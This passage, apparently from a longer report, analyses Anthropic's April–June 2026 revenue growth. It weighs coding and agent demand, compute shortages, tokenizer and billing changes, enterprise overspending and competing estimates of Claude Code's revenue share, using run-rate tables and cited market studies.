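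The session study shows that the work changed between October 2025 and April 2026. The share of Claude Code sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%. Operating software, which includes deploying programs and monitoring systems, rose from 14% to 21%, and writing and data analysis together rose from about 10% to 20%. The average session's work also became 27% more valuable, based on the researchers' estimates of what it would have cost on a freelance marketplace. More valuable work tends to use more tokens. In the June Index, chat and Cowork tasks typical of the best-paid third of occupations used about twice as many tokens as tasks typical of the worst-paid third. The average Claude Code session therefore probably used more tokens in April than in October, but neither report gives that number. The figure of ten actions per prompt is an average for all seven months, so it doesn't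 show whether the number of actions rose.

Users' growing experience may have mattered more than any of these shifts. According to the February study, new users of Claude Code let it act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people who had used it 750 times. The users who joined in January and February, doubling the product's base, would have been beginners in the first quarter and considerably more experienced in the second. If they followed the same path, they would have handed over more work in the spring even if nobody new had joined. This is an inference, because the study ended too early to cover their later use, but it would explain why revenue kept climbing after the first rush of sign-ups.

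### New models and longer tasks

Better models made long jobs practical. An agent that makes a mistake at step 12 of 50 may waste the other 38, so a small gain in reliability at each step lets users hand over much longer tasks. If a model gets each step right 98% of the time and can't recover from errors, it completes a 50-step job 36% of the time. At 99% it completes 61%. (Real agents often notice their errors and try again, which is one reason they use so many tokens.)

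METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, estimated that Anthropic's Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, could complete half of the software tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic released Opus 4.7 on April 16, 2026, two weeks into the second quarter. Anthropic's customers change models quickly. Lorica (2026) notes in *Anthropic's IPO*, citing the S-1, that models released in the six months before September brought in more than 80% of third-quarter revenue.

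However, Anthropic found that the longest turns lengthened smoothly from October to January, without the jump at each model release that one would expect if the models were the main cause. The researchers concluded that users were gaining trust and trying harder tasks, and that existing models could handle more independence than people gave them. This makes the agent explanation more plausible for the second quarter, because use could keep growing without a better model. It also makes the April release of Opus 4.7 weak evidence that tasks got longer.

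There are few direct figures on tokens per customer. Rolfes points to Vercel's production data for July, which showed token volume up 59% and spending up 37%, while the average price per token fell 13.6%. Token use grew faster than prices fell, as the agent explanation would predict. But July falls after the quarter, and the data covers all developers on Vercel's platform, so the increase could come from more developers as easily as from longer tasks.

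### Claude Cowork

If agents drove growth outside software, it should show in the adoption of Claude Cowork, which brings the agent loop to office work. The S-1 says Cowork's adoption outpaced Claude Code's at the same stage, which suggests that demand for agents extends well beyond programmers.

However, Cowork could have grown faster than Claude Code did at first and still have added little to the quarter's revenue. Claude Code took nine months from its research preview to reach a run rate of $1 billion. If Cowork had reached that level by April 1, less than three months after its preview began, and stayed there, it would have brought in $250 million over the quarter, under 4% of the $6.8 billion increase. To supply even a tenth of the increase, it would have needed an average run rate of about $2.7 billion, more than Anthropic announced for Claude Code a year after that product's preview.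 It is also unclear from the passage Rijo quotes whether adoption refers to users or revenue.

Cowork was also less accessible in the spring than it is now. It ran only on the desktop until July 7, a week after the quarter ended, when Anthropic brought it to the web and mobile phones (Dotson, 2026, *Anthropic brings Cowork out of the desktop and onto web and mobile*). *Claude Cowork expands to mobile and web* (Hale, 2026) mentions a cloud option introduced at the same time. In September, Anthropic began to merge Cowork with ordinary chat, and its *Claude Cowork and chat are now one Claude* announced the combined product for Pro and Max subscribers. These changes could have brought Cowork to many more people, but they came too late to affect revenue from April to June.

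Claude Code sessions also tend to use more expensive models. According to the June Index, Opus models served 54% of Claude Code sessions but only 10% of chat and Cowork conversations. The report combines chat with Cowork, so Opus's share of Cowork conversations alone could be higher. Still, most chat and Cowork conversations, taken together, ran on cheaper models, which fits the average of under $75 a month for Enterprise users who don't use Claude Code.

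Lorica gives a reason to doubt that office work will follow the same course as software. When code becomes cheaper to write, companies tend to write more of it, since there is always another feature to build, but processing insurance claims faster does not create more claims. He considers Cowork an important test of whether agents can take on longer work across a company, a test that had barely begun by June.

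Besides using Cowork, companies build their own Claude agents through the API for work outside software, such as customer service, sales or finance, and pay for every token. In the February study, Anthropic sampled almost a million tool calls, the individual actions agents take, from its public API. Software engineering accounted for nearly 50% of them. The rest were scattered across many uses, including business intelligence, customer service, sales, finance and e-commerce, none of which made up more than a few percentage points. The researchers warn that sampling single actions gives extra weight to long workflows such as software engineering. This makes the sample less useful for counting deployments but more useful for thinking about revenue, because long workflows also produce the largest bills.

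### Where the coding and agent explanations part

Claude Code is an agent, so coding revenue and agent revenue overlap. When a developer leaves Claude Code running for an hour, the bill counts as both. Most of the revenue increase belongs to both categories, so it can't be divided neatly between them.

The two explanations can be distinguished by whether Anthropic gained more users or more tokens per user, and by whether that gain came from software work or other work.

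| | More users | More tokens per user |
|---|---|---|
| Software work | Supports the coding explanation | Supports both |
| Other work | Supports neither; Claude simply reached more people | Supports the agent explanation only |

The strongest evidence for more users comes from software in the first quarter, when Claude Code's user base doubled in about six weeks. The strongest evidence for more tokens per user is the rise in daily spending per developer from about $6 to $13, but this also concerns software, so it fits both explanations. Both kinds of growth continued in the second quarter. Ramp's count of businesses paying Anthropic passed its count for OpenAI in April, and Axios reported that by early June companies were starting to resist the size of their AI bills.

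The revenue breakdown in the S-1 is modest evidence against the agent explanation. If longer tasks were the main cause, usage-based revenue should have grown faster than subscription revenue, because the price of a subscription does not depend on task length. Instead, subscription revenue in the first half of 2026 was 4.1 times that of all of 2025, while usage-based revenue was 3.4 times (both calculated from totals given by 华尔街见闻). Longer tasks could also have raised subscription revenue, since some subscribers may have moved to more expensive plans because their agents kept hitting the limits, but new subscribers are at least as likely a reason.

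By the end of September, the customers covered by net revenue retention were spending about nine times what they had a year earlier. But each customer is an organisation, so the measure doesn't distinguish between spending that rose because more employees used Claude and spending that rose because the same employees gave it more work.

Anthropic could settle most of this with data it already holds: the number of people using Claude in March and in June, the tokens each of them used, and the share of those tokens used for software. If tokens per user held steady, that would rule out the agent explanation. If tokens per user rose sharply but software's share stayed the same, the Journal's two causes would largely be one, developers giving longer jobs to a coding agent. The data would show that agents had become a separate source of growth only if software's share fell and tokens per user for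 other work rose.

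## The case that capacity, pricing and timing explain part of the jump

Part of the increase can be explained without the growth in demand between April and June that the coding and agent explanations assume. Customers who arrived in March paid for three full months in the second quarter, new computers let Anthropic serve people it had been turning away, and some customers paid more for the same work. The timing argument follows from Anthropic's own announcements, and the company also described its shortage of computers. The claim that prices rose comes mainly from firms that track or negotiate software bills.

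### When the run rate took off

| Date in 2026 | Run rate | Average rise per week (calculated) | Weekly growth (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1 | about $9 billion | – | – |
| February 12 | $14 billion | $0.8 billion | 7% |
| End of February | over $19 billion | $2.2 billion | 14% |
| April 6 | over $30 billion | $2.1 billion | 9% |
| Mid-May | over $47 billion | $3.1 billion | 8% |
| End of July | over $65 billion | $1.6 billion | 3% |

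Most of these figures come from Anthropic's announcements, which Willison collected. The end-of-February figure is from The Information's *The Math Behind Anthropic's Mad Revenue Growth*, which dates it only to the end of "last month". That month must be February, because the figure falls between those for February 12 and April 6. The July figure is from the Reuters source cited in The Next Web. On May 28, Anthropic (2026) wrote that the rate had crossed $47 billion "earlier this month", so the table uses May 15. A different day in May would change the weekly figures, but growth would still slow afterward.

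The run rate rose by $5 billion in the first six weeks of the year and by $16 billion in the next seven and a half. Demand therefore accelerated in the second half of February and in March, before the second quarter began. Large companies contributed to the rise. Anthropic had more than 500 business customers spending over $1 million a year in February and more than 1,000 by April 6 (Anthropic, 2026). Claude Code's weekly users had doubled by February 12, before most of the rise in the run rate. That order makes sense if companies gave developers access first and ran up larger bills over the following weeks.

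### What Anthropic carried into April

Anthropic announced a $30 billion run rate on April 6. If customers had kept spending as they did in March, with no further growth, second-quarter revenue would have been $7.5 billion. That is $2.8 billion more than first-quarter revenue, a difference equal to 41% of the actual increase (calculated).

The first quarter had no such head start. The run rate of about $9 billion at the end of 2025 implied quarterly revenue of $2.25 billion, only about $0.2 billion above Anthropic's revenue in the fourth quarter. That difference is less than a tenth of the first quarter's increase. Revenue grew by similar percentages in the two quarters, but almost all of the first quarter's growth came from sales added after the quarter began.

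The true share for the second quarter is probably higher than 41%. The April 6 figure mostly averages the previous 28 days of sales, so it reflects the pace around March 23. If sales were growing by 8% or 9% a week, the annual pace on April 1 was nearer $33 billion. A quarter at that pace would bring in about $8.3 billion, enough to account for roughly half of the increase.

All of this assumes that run rates and filed revenue measure the same thing. A rough check is to join the run rates in the table with straight lines and move them back two weeks to allow for the averaging. This gives revenue of about $4.9 billion for the first quarter and $12.3 billion for the second, compared with filed figures of $4.731 billion and $11.555 billion. The estimates are 4% and 6% too high, which are small errors for such a crude method, so a large difference in accounting is unlikely.

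Timing explains when customers started to spend more, but not why. The sales that Anthropic carried into April came from people who had begun to use Claude heavily in February and March, and coding and longer agent tasks could both explain that heavier use. Anything new in the spring, such as Opus 4.7, can explain at most the other half or so of the increase.

### A seller short of computers

Suppose a company's machines can handle 100 jobs an hour and customers send 125. The company turns away 25 jobs an hour, and its revenue stays the same however fast demand grows. If it adds 25% more machines, its revenue rises by 25% at once, even though demand hasn't changed.

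Anthropic was in a similar position in early spring, at least for part of the day. From March 13 to 28, it doubled how much subscribers could use Claude except between 8am and 2pm New York time on weekdays (Anthropic, 2026), which suggests that it had idle machines outside those hours. Towards the end of the month, it tightened access during those weekday hours. The allowance for each five-hour session ran out faster on the free, Pro and Max plans, and an Anthropic employee said that about 7% of users would hit limits they would not have hit before (PiunikaWeb, 2026). Weekly limits stayed the same, so people who could move their work to the evening lost little.

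When it announced a deal with Amazon on April 20, Anthropic acknowledged that growth in consumer use had hurt reliability for free, Pro, Max and Team users, especially at peak hours. Ji's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth* put the recent availability of Anthropic's core services at around 99.1%, which would mean almost 80 hours of downtime a year. The outages can't have cost much revenue directly, because even if customers never retried a failed request, the loss would be about 1% of sales.

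Turning customers away at busy times could have cost more. The weekday window covers 30 of the week's 168 hours. If a third of paid use fell in those hours, and Anthropic turned away a quarter of the demand during them, serving everyone would have raised revenue by 11%. Revenue was running at $7.5 billion a quarter when the quarter began, so that is about $0.8 billion, or 12% of the increase. Both fractions are assumptions and probably too high, because the session limits applied to people on flat plans, whose fees do not rise with use.

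Rationing subscribers could have raised revenue, since it left more computing capacity for customers who pay by the token. Willison's plan cost him $100 for the month of heavy use that he priced at about $1,200 in API charges. At the start of April, Anthropic stopped letting subscribers use their plans to power tools such as OpenClaw, a popular open-source program that can keep an agent running around the clock. Boris Cherny said in Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026) that capacity was limited and that Anthropic was "prioritizing our customers using our products and API".

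### New capacity and higher limits

Anthropic announced three large compute deals in five weeks, but only two were expected to add capacity during the second quarter. The agreement with Google and Broadcom on April 6 was for capacity Anthropic expected from 2027. The Amazon deal was to provide "significant" new capacity in the second quarter, using Amazon's Trainium2 chips, and nearly a gigawatt by the end of the year. On May 6, Anthropic took over all the computing capacity at Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis owned by Elon Musk's SpaceX. It has more than 220,000 Nvidia chips and draws over 300 megawatts, and Anthropic expected access "within the month". The announcements do not record when the machines began to serve customers.

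Anthropic raised three limits on the day of the SpaceX deal, two of them for Claude Code. It doubled the five-hour allowance for Pro, Max, Team and seat-based Enterprise plans, and it stopped reducing limits at peak hours for Pro and Max. Neither change brings in money directly, and either could have reduced sales of extra usage to people who reached their limits. The new limits may still have attracted subscribers or kept some from leaving.

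The third change, made with eight weeks of the quarter left, was a considerable rise in the API rate limits for Opus models. A rate limit caps how much work a customer's software can send in a given time. A company that has reached its cap cannot spend more, so raising the cap can increase its bill the same day. How much revenue this added depends on how many large customers had been at their caps, a number Anthropic has not published in any of these announcements.

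Judging by the run rates, the SpaceX machines probably did not set off the surge. Anthropic's run rate crossed $47 billion in May, and if it did so in the middle of the month, about two-thirds of the 28 days used to calculate it came before the deal. Growth then slowed, in both dollars and percentage terms, when the new capacity should have been arriving. Amazon's chips may have helped earlier in the quarter, but the run rate had also more than doubled between February 12 and April 6, before Anthropic announced any of the three deals. Revenue probably could not have kept rising in May and June without more capacity, but it also depended on customer demand.

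### Changes in price

The table lists the main changes in what customers paid, or were due to pay, up to the end of June.

| Change | Date | Possible effect on April–June revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 counts the same text as more tokens | April 16 | Higher bills for customers who pay by the token |
| Claude Code makes Opus 4.7 work harder by default | April 16 | Higher bills for the same customers |
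| Enterprise customers pay for usage on top of each seat | New contracts from November 2025, older ones at renewal | Higher bills from heavy users whose contracts had changed |
| Subscriptions stop covering third-party agent tools | Early April | Small, because users had a workaround |
| Subscribers get separate credits for programmatic use | Planned for June 15, then paused | None |

Anthropic did not change the list price of its Opus models. Opus 4.7 cost the same as the previous version, at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. Opus 4.8, released on May 28, had the same rates, with an optional fast mode at twice the price.

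Opus 4.7 came with a new tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens before the model reads it. If a tokenizer cuts the same page into more pieces, the customer pays more for that page at the same price per token. Anthropic disclosed at the launch that a given input could produce up to 35% more tokens. It also raised Claude Code's default effort level, which controls how much the model thinks before it answers, to "extra high". Thinking uses output tokens, which cost more than input tokens. Cherny wrote in a post, quoted in Gizmodo's *Anthropic Hiked the Price for Power Users*, that Anthropic had lowered the default to medium earlier in the year after users complained that Claude was using too many tokens.

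Jellyfish's *The Opus 4.7 Tokenizer Tax* treats the new tokenizer as a price increase, even though the list price did not change. Jellyfish, which sells software for measuring the work of engineering teams, studied 17,000 Claude Code users who had moved from Opus 4.6 to 4.7. After adjusting for differences in the type and amount of work they did, it estimated that the switch raised costs by 17% on average.

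OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests on to many companies' models, got a similar result from more than a million requests. In *Opus 4.7's New Tokenizer*, Summerville compared Anthropic's token counts with OpenRouter's own, which don't depend on the model. Opus 4.7's tokenizer produced 32% to 45% more tokens for the same text. Bills rose by less because cached text is discounted. For requests of more than 2,000 tokens, the cost of the same amount of text rose by 12% to 27%. For shorter requests, it fell slightly because Opus 4.7 gave much briefer answers.

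Anthropic says the model makes up for the extra tokens by working more efficiently. In its own coding test, Opus 4.7 got better results for the tokens it used at every effort level. However, Claude worked alone from a single prompt in that test, and Anthropic warned that the results might not carry over to interactive use. Summerville's method measures the cost of a given amount of text, so it would miss any saving from finishing a task in fewer steps. Jellyfish came closer to measuring the cost of the same work and still found an increase.

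Higher bills from Opus 4.7 could have added at most roughly $1.1 billion to second-quarter revenue, or 16% of the quarter's increase. That estimate assumes that 80% of revenue came from usage, as in the first half of the year, and that every customer billed by usage switched to the model on April 16 and paid 17% more for the same work. If only half of that spending went to the new model, which is more plausible because many sessions ran on cheaper models, the effect was under $0.6 billion, or 8%. It was smaller still if customers reacted to higher bills by using Claude less.

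### Changes in billing

Anthropic also changed how large organisations pay. Older Claude Enterprise contracts fixed a monthly price for each seat, at most $200, and that price covered usage up to a certain limit. Under the newer terms, described in Anthropic's *How am I billed for my Enterprise plan?*, the seat fee covers only access, and the customer pays for every token at API rates. An Anthropic spokesperson told Gizmodo that it introduced this model in November 2025 and set a single seat price of $20 in February. Many customers noticed only in April, as their old contracts ran out.

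Fredrik Filipsson, whose firm Redress Compliance helps companies negotiate software licences, said the change could triple costs for some customers. A developer on the old $200 seat who used $580 worth of tokens a month would now cost $600. An office worker who used $50 worth would cost $70, so a customer with mostly light users could pay less than before. The change raises Anthropic's revenue only where people use Claude heavily, as programmers are most likely to do.

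This billing change is the most likely to have affected second-quarter revenue, because it reached customers gradually, as contracts renewed. If renewal dates were spread evenly over the year, about a quarter of the older contracts would have switched between April and June, on top of those that had already switched. The added revenue depends on how many older contracts there were and how heavily their users used the service.

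CFOtech Australia reports that business customers also have to commit to a monthly sum based on Anthropic's estimate of their use, and pay it even if they use less. It says larger customers also lose API volume discounts of 10% to 15%, which by itself raises their bills by 11% to 18% (calculated). NPI Financial, which advises companies on buying technology, expected total costs to rise. These terms could have added to second-quarter revenue only from customers who had accepted them by June.

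*Anthropic’s Pricing Shift Puts AI Consumption Risk Back On Customers*, from the research firm Forrester, argues more broadly that the new terms move the risk of unexpectedly heavy use from Anthropic to its customers. That is true of the Enterprise plans, but Forrester also counts a change to individual subscriptions that never took effect.

The Decoder's *Claude subscriptions get separate budgets for programmatic use* reported that Anthropic planned to make that change on June 15. It would have separated interactive use, where a person works with Claude directly, from programmatic use, where a script or another company's app calls Claude through the subscription. Programmatic use would have drawn on a monthly credit of $20 to $200, depending on the subscription, and subscribers who ran out could have bought more at API prices. Anthropic paused the change on June 15, and its *Use the Claude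 Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (2026) confirms that programmatic use still counted against ordinary subscription limits. If the change had gone ahead, it would have applied to only the last 16 days of the quarter.

The pause also limited the effect of the April rule on tools like OpenClaw. The Decoder's *Anthropic backs off unpopular billing overhaul as price war with OpenAI looms* (2026) points out that users could still run OpenClaw under a subscription by routing it through Claude Code, which the June plan would have prevented. Some people presumably moved to metered billing in April anyway, but the heaviest users had the most reason to use this workaround.

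### Overspending and experiments

Metered billing also makes it easy to spend more than intended. Larger Enterprise customers receive a monthly invoice for their employees' usage. Administrators can check spending during the month and set a limit for the organisation or for each person, but without a limit the bill can keep growing. The clearest named example is Uber, which used up its 2026 AI budget within months.

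In the most extreme case, an unnamed AI consultant told Axios in late May that a client, also unnamed, had spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a single month after failing to limit employees' use. If the whole sum was new spending and fell in the second quarter, it accounted for 7% of the increase in revenue (calculated). The claim warrants caution because it comes from one anonymous source and implies that a single client supplied an eighth of Anthropic's monthly sales, which were about $3.9 billion at the May run rate.

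There is better evidence that companies were unsure what they were getting for their money. Axios reported in June that the consulting firm Bain had surveyed nearly 1,000 companies and concluded that after they invested in AI, "the value didn't arrive". 40% of the companies put their cost savings from AI below 10%. The survey covered AI in general, not Claude specifically, and companies can have good reasons to buy a coding agent besides savings, such as releasing software sooner. Jellyfish's data is more relevant, and the heaviest users in it spent ten times as much on tokens for about twice the output.

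These findings support the argument that some of the spring's revenue came from experiments. A company that is still learning what agents can do may let its staff use them freely for a few months, then keep only the uses that pay for themselves. An early investor in Anthropic told Axios that customers were starting to notice how much they spent on Claude, and called this a risk worth watching. Matt Rogers, who runs the household-technology company Mill, called the danger of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential". By mid-June, The Decoder was reporting that a growing number of enterprise customers were cutting their AI spending, as bills rose from $200 flat rates to several thousand dollars a month.

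Total spending kept rising, however. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*, relays a Financial Times report that put July's run rate at $65 billion, 38% above May's. If overspending or short trials had produced most of the second quarter's growth, revenue should have dipped once the bills arrived, and it did not. The half-billion-dollar month, if it happened, was too unusual for its end to show in the total.

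But the total can rise while many customers cut back, if others add more. The July figure also comes only a month after the quarter ended, so a company that began a six-month trial in March would still have been paying for the trial.

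## How much of the revenue came from coding

The Journal's explanation depends on what customers were buying. Published estimates of coding's share of Anthropic's revenue range from 8% to about 70%. They differ partly because people count different things as coding, and partly because people kept using a February figure long after it was out of date.

### Claude Code, coding and agents

Claude Code revenue is what customers pay to use that one product. Coding revenue is what they pay for software work that Claude does anywhere, including in Cursor, GitHub Copilot and tools that companies build for themselves. Agent revenue is what they pay for any task that Claude carries out over many steps, whether or not it involves coding. A customer's spending can count toward one of these categories and not another.

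| Example | Claude Code revenue | Coding revenue | Agent revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer has Claude Code repair a program | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A developer has Claude repair it inside Cursor | No | Yes | Yes |
| An analyst has Claude Code clean up sales data | Yes | No | Yes |
| A student asks Claude in a chat what an error message means | No | Yes | No |
| A retailer's Claude agent processes a refund | No | No | Yes |

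Even Claude Code revenue is hard to measure. A $20 Pro subscription covers both chat and Claude Code, so the figure depends on how the fee is divided between them. FutureSearch, a forecasting service, warns that any future official figure could be narrow, excluding general use of Claude's apps, or broad, also including metered API use.

### Where the estimates come from

The only firm figures come from Anthropic. In February it said Claude Code accounted for over $2.5 billion of its $14 billion run rate, or 18%. A slightly earlier estimate is consistent with this. According to IndiaNIC's *The Quiet Conquest*, WIRED reported in late January that Claude Code made up about 12% of revenue and had added $100 million of run rate by the end of 2025. If that $100 million came on top of the $1 billion Anthropic had announced for November, the total was $1.1 billion, or 12% of the $9 billion run rate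 at the end of the year.

The 8% estimate comes from the unofficial profile of Anthropic's finances that also listed its spring prices. Basu Ray (2026), in *Anthropic & Claude*, divided April's $30 billion run rate into four parts and gave Claude Code about $2.5 billion. The $2.5 billion figure was from February, and the total run rate had more than doubled since then. Basu Ray labelled the split an industry estimate and warned that it might be wrong. The split also put API and enterprise sales in a separate category worth 80% of revenue, although a large company's developers often pay for Claude Code at API rates. Rolfes compared the same $2.5 billion with May's $47 billion, which would make Claude Code's share just 5%. The share seems to fall from April to May only because both calculations use February's figure for Claude Code.

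The 50% to 60% estimate is much harder to trace. AI Tool Briefing's *Anthropic's $965B IPO*, published in early June, credits it to "reporting through the spring" and names no outlet. Anthropic said in February that enterprises supplied over half of Claude Code's revenue, and someone may have misread this as Claude Code supplying over half of Anthropic's revenue. There is no direct evidence that the estimate began this way, but no better source for it has turned up.

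The highest estimate comes from Park (2026), who wrote in *Anthropic's Q2 Revenue Overtook OpenAI for the First Time* that Claude Code contributed about $8 billion of the second quarter's revenue. Park cites the documents Bloomberg saw for the quarterly total but gives no source for the $8 billion. The number could be an annual rate mistaken for a quarterly one. If Claude Code had kept its February share, its annual run rate in the second quarter would have been $8.3 billion (calculated).

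The figures from Bloomberg, The Information and the Financial Times that have circulated about this period are totals for the whole company, so they don't show how much came from coding. SemiAnalysis sells its breakdown by product only to subscribers. Brookhart and colleagues say that a Journal article confirmed the accuracy of their firm's work, but the Journal's May projection was also a company total, so matching it would not show that the firm had divided the revenue correctly.

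In June, Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* said only the filing would show how revenue was split among the API, Claude Code and enterprise contracts. But according to FutureSearch, the S-1 and its amendments did not break down revenue by product.

### What each estimate would require

The table applies each share to second-quarter revenue of $11.555 billion. The last column assumes that Claude Code brought in 18% of first-quarter revenue, or about $0.85 billion, and that everything else brought in $3.9 billion. All the figures are calculated.

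| Claude Code's share | Its revenue, April–June | Multiple of its February pace | Everything else, April–June | Change in everything else from the first quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | $0.9 billion | 1.5 | $10.6 billion | up 174% |
| 18% | $2.1 billion | 3.3 | $9.5 billion | up 144% |
| 50% | $5.8 billion | 9 | $5.8 billion | up 49% |
| 60% | $6.9 billion | 11 | $4.6 billion | up 19% |
| 69% ($8 billion) | $8.0 billion | 13 | $3.6 billion | down 8% |

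The 8% figure would mean that Claude Code grew more slowly than the rest of Anthropic, after growing faster all winter. That is possible but odd, given that spending per developer roughly doubled by the spring.

The $8 billion estimate is even less plausible. It implies an average run rate of $32 billion over the quarter. To reach that from $2.5 billion on February 12, Claude Code's revenue would have had to double about every 25 days until the middle of May. At the start of the year, when developers were signing up in large numbers, it had taken about six weeks to double.

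Revenue from everything else would also have had to shrink, even though Anthropic reported a sharp rise in consumer use that spring. This could be avoided only if Claude Code was much bigger in March than anyone reported. For the rest of the business to stay level, Claude Code would have needed $1.2 billion in revenue in the first quarter. It had made about $0.2 billion by mid-February, so it would have had to average roughly three times its February pace for the rest of the quarter. Claude Code would then account for all of the second quarter's increase, leaving none for the API, Cowork or ordinary subscriptions.

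The 50% and 60% estimates don't require a shrinking business, but they conflict with Gartner's estimate of the whole market. *Leading in Enterprise AI Coding Agents Requires More Than Product Momentum* put spending on enterprise coding agents from all suppliers at $9.8 billion to $11.0 billion a year as of April 2026. Half of Anthropic's April run rate would be $15 billion, more than that whole market. Individual developers, whom a count of enterprise spending would miss, could account for some of the gap, but they would have to be spending at least $4 billion a year on Claude Code to close it. An 18% share would be $5.4 billion, about half of Gartner's estimate, which is believable for the leading product.

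### Working back from September

Menlo Ventures published a useful later estimate in November. Its *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* reported that enterprise spending on the AI labs' own coding agents had grown from $1 billion a year to $24 billion. Rojas (2026), in *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year*, identifies these agents as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex and says they hold 70% of a $34 billion market. Menlo combined its own market analysis with a survey of nearly 400 US decision-makers, who together oversee more than $4 billion of AI spending. The polling firm Morning Consult ran the survey from September 8 to 26, and Menlo's totals are annual rates as of September, according to 岳 (2026), in *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍*, a Chinese report on the study.

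Menlo is an Anthropic investor, so any bias in its estimate is probably towards a large figure for Claude Code. This makes the estimate a more useful check on the high claims. Its figure of $24 billion for two products in September is well below the $32 billion that Park's figure implies for Claude Code alone in the spring.

FutureSearch split the $24 billion between Claude Code and Codex according to how many developers use each. It cites a mid-2026 survey by JetBrains, which makes programming tools, in which 39% used Claude Code at work and 16% used Codex. That ratio gives Claude Code $17 billion, slightly below the middle of FutureSearch's range of $16 billion to $19 billion. The method assumes that every user spends the same amount, which is surely wrong. But using Anthropic's and OpenAI's shares of enterprise API spending instead, which Menlo puts at 55% and 31%, gives $15.3 billion,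 so the estimate doesn't depend much on which measure is used.

Sacra estimates that Anthropic's run rate rose from $65 billion in July to $80 billion at the end of October, which suggests about $73 billion at the time of the survey in mid-September. Claude Code would then have been 23% of the total, compared with 18% in February. The second quarter lies between those two dates, and a share of about 20% would make Claude Code's revenue for the quarter $2.3 billion.

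Claude Code's revenue may not have grown in step with the company's. If its run rate grew at a constant percentage rate from $2.5 billion in February to $17 billion in September, it was $5.7 billion in mid-May, and Claude Code earned about $1.4 billion in the quarter. If the run rate instead reached $17 billion by April and then stopped growing, Claude Code earned about $4.3 billion. A reasonable range is therefore 12% to 37% of the quarter's revenue. The upper figure leaves out individual subscribers, whom Menlo does not count, but it assumes five months without growth while Anthropic's total more than doubled, so the true figure is unlikely to be higher.

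Claude Code's share of the increase affects the Journal's ranking. If its revenue was $2.3 billion, Claude Code supplied about $1.5 billion of the $6.8 billion increase, a little over a fifth. Even at $4.3 billion, it would have supplied only about half. Claude Code was probably Anthropic's fastest-growing large product, but on these figures it did not produce most of the increase by itself. Whether coding as a whole did depends on how much developers spent on Claude outside Claude Code.

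### Coding outside Claude Code

Some of Claude Code's revenue has to be subtracted first, because people also use it for work other than coding. PulseAugur's *Anthropic's Claude Code shows growing value and broad user adoption* collects posts in which Anthropic said that more than half of sessions were for writing or fixing code. Data analysis and writing other than code had reached about a fifth of sessions by April. If those sessions cost as much as the others, about a fifth of Claude Code's revenue wasn't for coding.

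Anthropic also earns coding revenue through other companies' products. Sacra's *Claude Code as Distribution Wedge* estimates that Cursor was earning $2 billion a year in early 2026, not far behind Claude Code. But Cursor keeps part of that money and spends the rest on its own models and those of several suppliers. Even if Cursor had paid all of it to Anthropic, the total would have been $500 million a quarter, about 4% of Anthropic's second-quarter revenue.

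Menlo's estimate for the whole coding market outside Claude Code and Codex is $10 billion a year in September. Suppose these companies spent half their revenue on models and Anthropic received 55% of that, in line with its share of enterprise API spending. Anthropic would have earned about $0.7 billion a quarter from them by September, and presumably less in the spring. (The half is an assumption. A company that sells heavy agent use at a flat price could easily spend more.)

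Coding applications alone probably did not bring in most of Anthropic's revenue. Even if Menlo's entire $34 billion coding market had gone to Anthropic, including what customers paid for Codex, it would have been 47% of Anthropic's run rate in September.

Some companies also connect Claude directly to their own software and have it write, test or review code. Menlo's $34 billion covers applications, so it presumably excludes this spending, and no one has published an estimate of it. The nearest evidence is Anthropic's API sample, in which software engineering made up nearly half of the tool calls. Tool calls have no fixed price, so that share doesn't measure revenue, but it is large enough to make it unlikely that all the coding revenue came from Claude Code and Cursor.

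Two venture capital firms, a16z and Menlo, disagree about how far coding leads other business uses of AI. a16z's *Where Enterprises Are Actually Adopting AI* calls it the dominant use "by nearly an order of magnitude", ahead of customer support and search. In Menlo's figures, coding is only about a third larger than the next category, chatbots, which took $25 billion. The firms divide the market differently, and pasting code into a general chatbot could count as coding for one and chat for the other. Neither estimate is specific to Anthropic.

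A low estimate for all coding starts with $1.4 billion from Claude Code, subtracts a fifth for non-coding work, and adds $0.3 billion from Cursor and Copilot, assuming they still spent at their 2025 rate. The total is $1.4 billion, or 12% of the quarter's revenue. A high estimate takes $4.3 billion from Claude Code and counts half of all remaining revenue as coding, in line with coding's share of tool calls, for a total of $7.9 billion, or 68%. Park's $8 billion is therefore just about conceivable as an upper limit for all coding revenue, but not as revenue from Claude Code alone.

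The low end of that range assumes no revenue from companies' own coding tools, and the high end assumes that Claude Code stopped growing in April. Both assumptions are unlikely. A share between a quarter and three-fifths seems more likely, but this is a judgement, and the evidence doesn't establish whether coding supplied more than half of the quarter's revenue.

### Agent work

The evidence supports only a lower limit for agent revenue. It was at least $1.4 billion, the low end of the range for Claude Code's revenue, because almost everything people do in Claude Code counts as agent work. The total was surely well above that, since it also includes revenue from Cursor's agents, customer-service agents and Cowork.

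One of Menlo's figures looks like a quick way to estimate the total. Agents now generate 80% of all tokens on OpenRouter, another company in Menlo's portfolio. Agent traffic there overtook human traffic in early February and has since grown 37-fold, while human traffic has grown fivefold. If the ratio of agent to human traffic changed steadily, agents produced roughly 70% of the tokens in mid-May.

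OpenRouter's traffic is good evidence that agents spread quickly in the spring, but that 70% can't be applied to Anthropic's revenue. OpenRouter carries many companies' models, including very cheap ones, and agents reread a lot of text, which is billed at a discount. The growth rates also differ, since Anthropic's run rate rose about fivefold between February and September, far less than 37-fold.

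The published split between usage-based sales and subscriptions doesn't show how much revenue came from coding, because Claude Code, coding as a whole and agent work all bring in both. Quarterly revenue for Claude Code, with a stated rule for dividing subscriptions that also cover chat, would show how much that product brought in, but it would leave out Cursor and every company that builds its own tools. To measure coding as a whole, Anthropic would have to sort its paid usage by type of work and add up what customers were charged for each type in the first and second quarters. It already sorts Claude Code sessions by purpose for its research, so the missing step is to link usage to charges. Marking which charges came from multi-step tasks would also give the revenue from agents.

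## Which customers paid

Anthropic has published much more about how much its customers spend than about what they use Claude for. Many of these figures describe the second quarter only indirectly, because they run through September 30, 2026, and so include the third quarter, when revenue was higher than in the first two quarters combined.

### Customers by size

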